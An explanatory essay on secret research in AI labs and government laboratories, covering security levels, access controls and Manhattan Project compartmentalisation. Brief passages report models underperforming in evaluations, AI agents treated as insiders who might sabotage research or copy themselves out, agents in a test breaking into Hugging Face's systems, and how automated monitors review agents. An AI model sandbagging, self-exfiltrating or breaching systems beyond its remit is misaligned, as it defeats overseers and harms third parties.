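# Secret Research in Private and Government-Linked Laboratories, and Who Can Check It

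## What secret research is, and why it is hard to oversee

Secret research is scientific or technical work whose existence, methods or results a laboratory deliberately keeps from outsiders. Governments did it on a very large scale during the Second World War, when the Manhattan Project developed the first atomic bombs, and they still do it in nuclear, military and intelligence work. Companies also keep research secret, usually to protect a product they have not yet sold. In the 2020s the firms that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems became a prominent example, because they have ordinary trade secrets to protect and their technology interests both foreign spies and their own governments.

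Oversight of secret research is the ability to learn what a project is doing, judge it, and get it corrected or stopped. A company's directors, its employees, hired assessors, government inspectors or a parliament may try to exercise it. All of them depend on information, which a secret project restricts by design.

### Secrecy and its neighbours

Secrecy means deliberately limiting who may know something, whether or not the reason is good. A company that trains a new AI model and tells only the forty people working on it is keeping a secret, but that alone does not show whether the company is behaving well. Lee, in *Bok*, quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok, who holds that every lie needs a justification but does not presume the same of secrets. People also keep passwords and surprise parties secret.

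Confidentiality is the duty not to pass on information received in trust. An outside assessor has this duty after signing an agreement not to share a laboratory's test results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than a hundred experts helped prepare, defines privacy as a person's right to control how others access or process data about them. An engineer's medical file, for example, would stay private even in a laboratory that published everything else. Opponents of disclosure sometimes invoke privacy, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states that the vast majority of what outsiders want to know about AI models involves no personal information.

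Concealment is secrecy that keeps information from someone who has a right or a duty to check it. Suppose a chemical spill happens in a closed laboratory. Managers who don't tell the newspapers are keeping a secret, but if they don't tell the safety inspector, they are concealing the spill, because the inspector has a duty to check it.

That makes concealment hard for outsiders to detect. For example, AI companies usually disclose little about the data they train their models on. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting intellectual property and making the model more secure, but add that withholding this information can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. An outsider has no way to tell which reason applies.

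### Who owns the laboratory, and who runs it

A private company owns its premises, employs its researchers and, within the law, decides what to publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, are laboratories of this kind. For the most part, no outside authority had to approve their decisions to keep research secret.

Some laboratories are owned by the government but managed day to day by a contractor. This model comes from the Manhattan Project, when the US government asked the University of California to operate what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, the government owned the site, buildings and equipment, while the university provided the employees and managers. Sixteen of the US Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories now work this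 way. The exception, according to Anderson's *Director's Corner*, is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government both owns and operates. Sandia's corporate parents have included Western Electric, Lockheed Martin and, since 2017, Honeywell.

The government uses contractors to run laboratories partly for flexibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that many federal restrictions, including those on pay and hiring, do not apply to contractors. According to the Department of Energy's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor carries out day-to-day operations. The government therefore has the right, as owner, to inspect the laboratories, but the department has to learn much of what happens in them from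 the contractor's employees. Sandia National Laboratories presents this distance from government as a strength, saying that it largely insulates scientists from political pressure and leaves them free to speak out. That may well be true, but it is the laboratory's own view, and the politicians from whom its scientists are insulated are also among its overseers.

When a private company does classified work, such as designing a secret bomber, it may own the plant and employ the engineers, but the government decides what is secret and who may learn it. Some of the company's directors may not be allowed to know what it is building because they lack a clearance, which is an official finding, after a background check, that a person is fit to hold secret information.

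### What an AI company has to protect

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced AI models at the time of its development. Such a model is a very large network of connected nodes. During training, engineers feed the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. But the result is a set of computer files, and anyone who copies them has the model.

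A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point during training. Each checkpoint is itself a working model. The robotics guide *Model Checkpoint* points out that a robot running a trained model is running a checkpoint. A company can therefore hold many versions of what it calls one model, and test results for one version may not apply to another.

Those tests are called evaluations. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, how it behaves, where it is vulnerable or what effects it might have. For example, engineers might have a model try to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets.

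A company also has know-how, which is harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its value with language models from 2012 to 2023, for which better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and it can leak in a conversation at a conference. The experts consulted for the paper rated such human routes as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. A laboratory that takes this risk seriously ends up restricting what its staff tell one another, including those best placed to notice that something is wrong.

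### Three reasons for secrecy

Laboratories usually justify secrecy as protection against theft, the spread of dangerous knowledge, or the loss of commercial advantage. A thief who copies a model's weights or the know-how behind it avoids most of the years of work and, at the frontier, the billions of dollars that the developer spent. Some knowledge, such as a recipe for a pathogen or a method of getting round a model's safeguards, helps anyone who reads it do harm. A company also loses any lead its methods or plans gave it if it reveals them to competitors.

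Labs have serious security reasons for keeping research secret. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design their models. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, which evaluates AI models, argues for much more openness but grants that transparency sometimes weakens security. It notes that keeping even a model's existence secret gives some protection, because thieves do not know to look for it.

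It is unclear how much secrecy these reasons justify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* maintains that developers can publish general details about risks without weakening security, especially where other models have already demonstrated the same risks, and that companies already compile much of the desired information for their own use. This seems right, but it applies less to the particulars of a safeguard or an unannounced project, which a person worried about danger would most want to examine.

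The strength of the reasons for secrecy also depends on who wants access. A recipe that should not be published in a journal may be safe with one inspector who has a clearance and a locked office. Still, each additional person who knows a secret could leak it, so there is always some reason to keep the inspector out.

### The checker's difficulty

Judging whether a secret project is dangerous requires much of the information that the secrecy protects. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) examine this conflict for models that AI companies use in-house. They would like to know how long such a model runs without a human steering it, and what proportion of the changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews. These details would help an assessor judge how large an accident could become, but they could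 also show a competitor where in the process the company uses its models. The share of computing power that goes to internal use indicates how fast the company is automating its research, and it also reveals strategy. A full description of the safeguards would reassure a regulator but also help an attacker evade them.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties through secure channels. They concede that summaries can limit public embarrassment but cannot remove the risk that a regulator who sees the details will find the practice concerning. It is odd to count this as a drawback, since regulators examine the details to find such problems. They answer that a company is better off learning of a problem before it grows into an incident. A far-sighted management might agree,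 but one with a release date next month might not. If it withholds the details from a regulator who is entitled to them, it has moved from secrecy into concealment, even though it still cites trade secrets as the reason.

Project staff also usually decide what the checker sees. For example, the developer of an AI model knows what data went into it, what safety problems came up during development and how it did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that much of this stays undisclosed. A checker can request only documents she has some reason to think exist, and staff then choose which ones answer the request. Even without lying, they may leave her with a false picture by answering exactly what she asked.

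Governments that keep secrets from their own citizens face a similar problem. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) cites the political theorist Dennis F. Thompson, who holds that the conflict between secrecy and accountability arises within the democratic process itself, because holding officials to account requires publicity and officials do some of their work in secret. Whoever checks an AI project also cannot wait for the product to be released because, as METR argues, an unreleased model can already cause harm through theft, misuse by insiders or unintended behaviour.

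### Four questions of oversight

Whether anyone can oversee a secret project comes down to four questions:

1. Does the checker know the project exists?
2. Can the checker see the evidence?
3. Can the checker understand it?
4. Can the checker act on it or tell others?

A no to any of them can be enough to defeat oversight, however good the other answers are.

Legal scholarship offers the most useful way to classify secrets by whether outsiders know they exist. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) observed that writers on government secrecy had looked at what secrets are about and what they are for, but had paid little attention to their structure, which includes how many people know a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Pozen calls a secret deep when a small group of similar officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something, and shallow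 when the public understands that it is being denied a particular item. Most secrets fall somewhere between the two.

American citizens can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Unredacted's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) notes that it is difficult to request information one does not know exists. Regulators face the same problem with an unannounced project inside an AI company. A secret can also be deep for one checker and shallow for another, as when a chief executive knows of a project and the board does not. Even people who know a secret exists may not know what it contains. The legal scholar Condon draws attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or potentially illegal government conduct.

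To see the evidence, an outsider needs access to records, to people who will talk and, in the case of AI, to the system itself. In much of science, an outsider who doubts a result can repeat the experiment, but this is hardly possible with frontier models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the figure has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Without the developer's cooperation, or a legal power to compel it, an independent researcher can examine only what the company has chosen to release.

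Overseers may not understand research even when nobody hides anything. A legislator with every page of a warhead's test data would still need a physicist to interpret it. With AI, even experts often cannot explain a model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers frequently cannot trace how a given input leads a model to a given output, and that performance in tests does not reliably predict behaviour in use. In some experiments, models have performed below their actual ability in evaluations. Developers share much of this ignorance, so an honest engineer asked whether a model is safe may answer "we don't know". It can be hard to tell whether a company is withholding information or does not understand its own model, and the remedies differ, because a right of access does not help with the second problem.

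A checker may know about secret work and still be unable to do anything about it. The Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2026) discusses Poland's part in extraordinary rendition, the secret American programme that moved terrorism suspects between countries outside the ordinary legal process. Polish leaders knew about it, but intelligence cooperation with the Americans fell under a NATO top-secret classification. They also regarded the alliance with the United States as protection against Russia and judged that helping was a necessary security measure. Polish voters could have removed them but did not know about Poland's part in the programme. An assessor inside an AI company has far less power than a head of government, but a confidentiality agreement can constrain her in a similar way. If it lets her report a danger only to the company, her warning goes no further than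 the people who run the project.

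## Badges, clearances and permissions: how access is controlled

An outsider who wants evidence from a closed laboratory meets the same barriers as the people who work there. To work on the weights of an unreleased model, an engineer at a frontier AI company might pass through gates, doors, access lists and software checks, nearly all of which leave a record. AI companies publish little about the strictest of these barriers, which governments have used for decades.

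### From the street to a closed room

The outermost barrier is the perimeter. In the November 2024 version of its security terms for business customers, OpenAI promises locked doors and gates, guards on site day and night, and cameras over entrances, exits and common areas. Visitors must identify themselves, sign in and follow an escort protocol. These measures keep strangers out and produce video footage and a list of visitors, but they do not stop an attacker who comes in over the internet, and an escort may not realise what a visitor is looking at. The terms are better evidence than a press release because customers can presumably hold OpenAI to them, though phrases such as "industry best practices" leave the company a lot of discretion.

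At the door, the same terms require staff to use either a biometric reader or a photo badge with a PIN. A biometric reader compares a feature of the body, such as a fingerprint, with a stored copy. Someone who finds a lost badge therefore can't get in with it alone. But our engineer can still hold the door for a stranger. To deal with this, high-security buildings use a mantrap, a small vestibule whose inner door opens only after the outer one has closed. OpenAI logs entries and exits, so a manager can check later when someone used the engineer's badge to enter or leave. If the door takes a badge and a PIN, the log doesn't prove that it was her, because she could have lent both to a colleague, which is harder to do with a fingerprint.

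OpenAI tightened its security in 2024 and 2025, according to a Financial Times report that McKay summarises in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. The changes began quietly in the summer of 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and OpenAI accused it of copying GPT models by training on their outputs. Staff now needed a fingerprint scan to enter certain office areas. The company also strengthened security at its data centres, hired its security chief from the defence contractor Palantir and put Paul Nakasone, a retired general, on its board to help oversee cyber threats. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that OpenAI installed security airlocks, and doubts that China was the only motive, because Meta was then offering OpenAI's researchers enormous sums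 to change employer. Fingerprint scanners would do little to stop those researchers from taking their knowledge of OpenAI's methods to Meta. Both accounts rest on the same newspaper report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Governments discuss their most sensitive intelligence in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room that meets a US intelligence standard called ICD 705. The standard covers wall construction, intruder alarms, soundproofing, and shielding against the faint electromagnetic signals from which a spy outside could reconstruct what is on a screen. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, adapts these rules for AI companies. It would put every machine with access to protected information inside a "Red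 Zone" with mantraps at the entrances.

Such a room prevents eavesdropping and, if guards also ban phones, photography of screens. Its entry log is shorter and more informative than the front door's, because few people have a reason to enter. The room can't stop an authorised person from remembering what she saw, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a glimpse of a screen is enough to convey some know-how.

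A government official certifies a SCIF. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the room instead. This is convenient, and perhaps unavoidable while the secrets belong to the company, but it means that a company could follow the draft fully without anyone from outside having seen the room.

### Who counts as trustworthy

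The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, grants people two kinds of clearance, L and Q, after a background check. Restricted Data is the legal name for information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. People with an L clearance may see only the lowest grade of Restricted Data, but also some other classified information up to the Secret level. People with a Q clearance may see Restricted Data up to Top Secret. Holders of either clearance also need a work-related reason to see any particular document.

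Clearances let the government turn people away before they see anything secret, for example because of undisclosed foreign contacts or large debts. They are much weaker against someone who was loyal when investigated but became resentful or indebted years later, so agencies keep checking people who already hold one. A clearance file covers the holder's personal history and doesn't record what they do at work each day.

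An AI company can't give its staff a government clearance to protect its own trade secrets. It can run background checks, which OpenAI promises in its terms "where legally permissible" for employees who have access to customer data or support its services. In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues go further and propose five levels of vetting, the highest of which require interviews with the employee and her references. Only people at the top level could enter a Red Zone without an escort. They call this the strongest version of a clearance that a private company can feasibly manage, but leave open whether it is strong enough or the government would have to take part. Private vetting does seem limited, since a company has no lawful way to search intelligence files that might name a foreign spy.

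### From the desk to the weights

Once she is inside, our engineer still can't open the project unless she is on its access list. McKay reports that when OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename "Strawberry", only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. OpenAI calls this "information tenting". One person familiar with the policy told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing", and the company later refined it. An access list keeps out curious colleagues, but also careful ones who might have noticed a problem. It can't prevent people from overhearing conversations about the project. The list is also valuable to anyone who later investigates the project, because it shows who was in a position to know about the work.

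Account permissions apply the same idea to software. Most companies assign roles, which are bundles of permissions that go with a job, and try to follow the principle of least privilege, under which each account gets only the access the job requires. OpenAI's terms describe a review of requests for access to stored customer data, periodic audits of who has which permissions, and prompt removal of access when an employee leaves. These rules limit what a thief can do with a stolen password. But they fail unnoticed when an employee changes teams and keeps her old permissions, and they don't stop someone from misusing access that her job requires. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies, the kind of theft that an engineer's legitimate access can make possible.

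The most sensitive actions require more than one person. The US military requires two authorised people to be present for any work on a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Anthropic's 2025 report on its security and deployment safeguards describes a comparable control for model weights. An employee who needs access plugs in a physical security key, gives a reason, and waits for a second party to approve the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. OpenAI has had a similar rule since at least 2024, when Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* described multi-party approval for access to unreleased weights.

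The control only partly resembles the nuclear rule. The second soldier stays in the room and watches, whereas the second employee, as Anthropic describes the control, approves a request and need not see what happens next. Anthropic's stated aim is also narrower, to make the weights harder to reach for a hacker who takes over one employee's account. The control does this well, but it doesn't stop two people who conspire, or an approver with a long queue who approves every request. It also can't stop a project that management wants, because management chooses the approvers. Still, it records two names, a time and a stated reason, which is a more useful record than any barrier described so far leaves.

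The weights may be kept on an isolated network. The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, in which the protected machines have no connection to any outside network. McKay writes that OpenAI keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never go online. Wilkins implies that all the company's computers are cut off, which seems unlikely because it sells an online service. Both describe a rule that machines can't connect to outside networks without approval.

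A less drastic measure is to limit how fast data can leave the network. RAND estimates that frontier models take up terabytes. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 33 minutes. At one megabyte per second it would take 23 days, and at ten kilobytes per second more than six years. Anthropic announced preliminary limits in May 2025 and expects that they will eventually make it very difficult to take a model's weights before someone notices. It reports that setting the limits also forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) develops the same approach, with the aim of slowing a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

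The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about bandwidth limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others said they wouldn't work and would badly hamper legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a research cluster has very different traffic from a server that answers millions of customers. Bandwidth limits can't protect secrets as small as a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

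An activity log should record everything our engineer does on these systems. The log doesn't block any action, although people who know about it may behave better. Its value depends on someone reading it and nobody being able to alter it, and the administrators who maintain a log are often the people best able to delete entries. For its two highest security levels, RAND recommends protecting the logs in hardware rather than relying on software that an intruder or administrator could change.

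### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave the industry a common scale for all this. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, among them government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and asked which attackers could manage which kinds of theft. They then defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand:

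1. SL1 should stop amateurs.
2. SL2 should stop most professionals who make a moderate effort or aren't aiming at this company in particular.
3. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
4. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups.
5. SL5 could plausibly stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

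Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL2 consists mostly of basic security practices, such as using strong passwords, testing defences, and keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. It is not meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds multiparty authorisation, fewer people with access, and software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them easily. At SL4, a company bans unauthorised devices and occasionally tests the integrity of its employees. SL5 requires a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, and eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

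The scale is only approximate, because RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND treats this as a trade-off between security and productivity, which better software can ease.

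### Where the companies stood in 2026

By then companies had widely accepted that model weights need protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the features common to twelve companies' policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier AI companies broadly at SL3, but this is one commentator's estimate, and the same piece gives a reason to doubt it. According to press reports, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access, and a company at SL3 is supposed to have secured its suppliers to its own standard. The incident doesn't show that the weights were within reach, because people can use a model without being able to copy its weights.

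Anthropic's account of its protections does not exactly match RAND's SL3. Its 2025 report describes more than a hundred new controls meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic insiders". It excludes sophisticated insiders, employees who work for a foreign state, and state hackers who specifically target the company. SL3 covers insider threats without distinguishing basic from sophisticated ones, though its main example is disgruntled employees. Anthropic was open about the limits of its protection, which few companies are.

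On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI therefore imposed stricter controls on internal work with Astra: isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption and protection for the weights, and more monitoring. It paused any internal activity with the model that didn't yet meet these requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the news first, with OpenAI as its source.

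Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to environments that met the new standard. Safety and alignment research had priority. Engineers had also removed shared services that an attacker might exploit and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay open even when no one needs them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

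OpenAI admits to "great cost and delays", including delays to its flagship model, so it is taking access control seriously. But all three posts describe the requirements by category, and none gives a RAND level. An outsider can't tell from them whether a particular workload met the standard on the day it resumed, or whether someone made an exception. Any adequate record of those decisions would be in OpenAI's own systems.

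Nobody in this debate claims that any company has reached SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, years to spend and up to a billion dollars. They focus on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, because a company can't build a secure data centre in a few weeks during an emergency. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical commentary on the companies' claims, accepts SL3 as appropriate for the models of its time but argues that real assurance would take SL5. Its author still advises even a safety-minded company against adopting SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would then rush it. If that is right, no single security department can make a good decision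 about how far to lock up the most powerful models.

### Insiders without badges

The stricter rules for Astra also protect against insider threats from AI agents. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, such as a terminal or a browser. To do useful work in a laboratory, it needs an account, a password or key, and permission to read some files and change others. But it has no fingerprint or home address, and many copies can work at the same time. Thiergart and colleagues describe AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves outside the laboratory as a distinct form of insider threat, though their draft has no measures specific to it yet. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already lists restrictions on running models under the heading "Insider threats", next to employee screening.

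In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that, before it expanded its monitoring, it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The company now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its earlier model, and for every use of Astra with tools.

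It is often less clear who grants an AI agent's permissions and who can withdraw them than it is for a human employee. An engineer who starts an agent under her own account gives it her own permissions, perhaps without thinking of this as granting access, and the log may then show her name beside actions she never saw. It would be more sensible to give each agent its own account with a short expiry date and to name a person responsible for it. A second person could then approve the agent's access to model weights, just as for an employee. That approver should be a human, at least while companies are still learning how their agents behave.

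Reviewing what agents do is harder, because there is far too much of it for people to read, so OpenAI has software look first. Detectors examine a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and available reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is the right default, but the research team has an interest in carrying on, and the post gives no outside body a role in the decision. OpenAI says it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops.

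Laboratories are also starting to use AI to grant and check access. In a 2024 description of its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that GPT-4 suggested suitable roles to employees who needed a resource, with humans in place to catch wrong suggestions. Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. By August 2026, OpenAI expected models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. Automated checking may be the only way to keep up with thousands of agents. But a flaw shared by several copies of a model could affect both the agent that requests a permission and the one that checks its use, so somebody also needs to review the settings of the checking agents.

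### Who may read the records

Security departments keep access records to catch intruders, but an overseer could use the same records to answer many questions. Suppose a company tells its board that the safety team examined a model before anyone used it for internal research. A director could compare the date of the safety team's report with the first entry in the model's access log. She could also check whether any member of that team was on the project list, or count how often the second approver refused a request. She wouldn't need to see the weights or understand how the model works. Names, dates and reasons for access reveal fewer technical secrets than almost anything else the laboratory holds, though a rival would learn something from a list of who works on what.

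The records don't capture conversations, and they can't show whether a stated reason was true. OpenAI was still improving its collection of security logs in August 2026, so some older entries that an investigator would want may not exist. There are also good reasons to restrict access to the logs. A spy could use them to choose whom to bribe, and a manager could search them for the employee who spoke to a regulator.

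Outsiders currently get very little information about access controls. OpenAI's terms provide for an independent auditor to review its security practices periodically against recognised standards, and for customers to receive "summary details" on request. Anthropic also employs outside auditors and penetration testers, and reports that an early audit produced important suggestions for improving its controls. Such audits are designed to test whether security controls work, not whether the protected project is a good idea or whether the company has described it honestly. Under OpenAI's governance framework, material changes to the framework go to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, but the framework doesn't mention giving either of them the access logs. If the executives who approved a project also decide whether a director, an outside evaluator or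 a government inspector may read the logs, the board will see only the entries those executives choose to pass on.

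## Need to know: what compartmentalisation protects and what it costs

Compartmentalisation means dividing a project so that each group knows only its own part. It applies the need-to-know rule, under which people get information only if their task requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. Access lists and permissions enforce the rule, but someone first has to decide who needs to know what. That decision also determines who could notice a mistake.

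The argument for compartmentalisation has three premises:

1. The fewer people know a secret, the fewer leaks there are.
2. Managers can divide the work so that each group does its part without knowing the rest.
3. The project does not need the people it leaves out.

If all three premises are true, telling people more than their tasks require adds risk and has no benefit. But the third premise is ambiguous. A project may be able to finish without a particular safety engineer even if only she would notice what is wrong with it.

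### Groves's rule

The Manhattan Project tested these premises on a very large scale. At its peak it employed 160,000 people in 39 states and Canada, according to the Library of Congress. President Roosevelt had asked for "absolute secrecy" in March 1942. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project, from Congress as well as from the enemy.

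General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, made compartmentalisation the rule. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, supervisors told most employees only what they needed to know, and those employees could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. No one could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

Groves had reason to think the work would divide well. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argues that Groves regarded the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one of many critical components. Most of his employees were not trying to solve an open problem in physics. A factory worker can watch a dial properly without knowing what the factory makes, at least while nothing unusual happens.

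### Whether fewer people means fewer leaks

The first premise is hard to deny, other things being equal, but the Manhattan Project still leaked often. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) cites the project's official history, which records over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. That is roughly one leak for every hundred people employed at the project's peak.

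Most of these leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, for example, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. Nobody can say how many more leaks there would have been without Groves's rule. But employees who know only their own part can reveal only that part, so compartmentalisation probably limited what the leaks contained.

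Compartmentalisation did much less against spies. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes two at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, who sent information to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission, passed on details of the weapon's design. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, supplied data on implosion, a way of setting off the bomb by crushing its core inwards. Neither knew about the other, and Hall's material helped to confirm what Fuchs had sent. Everyone on the project needed a clearance, so both men were insiders whom the government had decided to trust, and a need-to-know rule cannot keep a secret from people hired to work on it.

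Security officers can easily mistake a critic of secrecy for a threat to it. Groves's officers read mail and monitored telephone calls, but Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that they did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. They also watched the physicist Leo Szilard, one of the fiercest critics of compartmentalisation. When security officials recommended in June 1943 that the surveillance stop, Groves insisted on continuing it "despite the barrenness of the results", according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*.

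The first premise also assumes that people outside the circle do not already know the secret. Vannevar Bush, who directed government uranium research before the army took over, doubted this. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Bush overrode the refusal. Wellerstein recounts his argument that newspapers and scientific journals were already speculating about the subject, so it might be safer to bring doubtful scientists in, swear them to secrecy and watch them. Bush suggested that the government might eventually do this with practically every physicist who had the relevant background. On this view, a larger circle can leak less than a smaller one, because outsiders who have worked out the secret have not sworn to keep it.

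Bush had a point. Early in 1945, seven Indian scientists on an official visit to the United States asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors said they had deduced what the Americans were doing, as any technical person might have.

### The exception at Los Alamos

Los Alamos is the best evidence against the second premise, because the people who had to solve its hardest problems would not accept the division. Groves at first wanted to put the scientists in uniform. He backed down because many of the people J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was trying to recruit objected strongly, but he reserved the right to impose military status later. Oppenheimer wanted free communication inside the laboratory and conceded that this required tight controls against leaks.

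By June 1943 Oppenheimer had decided that people could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could give access to particular pieces of information, while division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with the right clearance. The library kept a list of who had access to which secret documents. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation and asked only that people think before they spoke.

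Badges marked the remaining divisions. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Guarding Science*, scientific and administrative staff and their secretaries had round white buttons and blue passes, which showed the highest level of access. Steam-plant operators had round bronze buttons and white passes, and official visitors had oblong white buttons. The Department of Energy's account differs slightly, with one colour for scientists, group leaders and other key personnel, and another for construction workers and clerical employees. That would put some secretaries in the lower group. Under either system, a badge controlled which areas its wearer could enter, but not which documents she could read.

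The laboratory also held a technical colloquium, soon weekly, where scientists from different groups discussed one another's work. Groves complained that they talked too much about the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale, and the two men agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. This compromise was based more on rank than on need to know, since a technician who built a part might well have known why it kept failing.

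Groves kept his rule between sites. He forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the project's Chicago laboratory and Oak Ridge plants. Los Alamos badly needed this information, partly because it was hard to plan a bomb without knowing when the material for it would arrive.

Groves took a risk by relaxing his rule at the site where Fuchs and Hall worked. They probably learned things from colleagues that a stricter rule would have kept from them. Yet the laboratory went from almost nothing to working weapons in less than three years, and scientists forbidden to discuss one another's problems probably could not have done that.

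### Szilard's complaint

Szilard thought compartmentalisation had nearly kept the United States from building the bomb. He set out his case in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, his notes from February 1944 for a meeting with Bush. From autumn 1940, Szilard (1944) wrote, the authorities had prohibited groups working on related parts of the uranium problem from exchanging information freely. He and Enrico Fermi were then studying nuclear fission at Columbia University, where Harold Urey was studying how to separate the rare form of uranium that splits most easily.

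Szilard and Fermi had already made the relevant nuclear measurements, but they had too little contact with Urey to realise that separated uranium would make a bomb light enough to be practical. British physicists, who could freely discuss both nuclear measurements and uranium separation, did realise it, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941. No one in the Columbia groups had failed at his assigned task, but each group had only part of the answer.

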